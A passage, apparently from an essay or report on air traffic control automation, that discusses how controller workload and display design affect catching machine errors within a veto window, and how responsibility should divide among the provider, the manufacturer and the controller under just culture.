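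The amount of other work matters as much as the 20 seconds. At 180 decisions an hour, a controller whose display allows a check in 10 seconds finishes 82 per cent of checks within 20 seconds, as calculated earlier for a veto window. With a display that requires 15 seconds per check, the same controller, working equally hard, finishes only 32 per cent in time. The provider chose the display and the traffic level, so it should answer for most of that difference. The manufacturer should answer for how the system handled the false speed, if the system could have compared that speed with the radar.

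Other facts would change the answer. If the controller had left the position without handing over the traffic, just culture might not protect them. If the turn had been visible for six minutes in light traffic, the provider could fairly ask the controller for a fuller explanation, although missing the error could still be an honest mistake.

A provider can settle much of this before the system enters service. It could state in the concept of operations how many decisions an hour it expects a controller to check and how much time a controller needs to have a fair chance of catching an error, with trial results to support both figures. If a controller missed an error when the traffic or the timing was outside those limits, the accountable manager would answer for it. Such a statement would not bind a court, but it would show what the provider knew. If the provider assumes in its safety case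 that controllers will miss half of the machine's errors, it can't reasonably treat each miss as a controller's personal failure.
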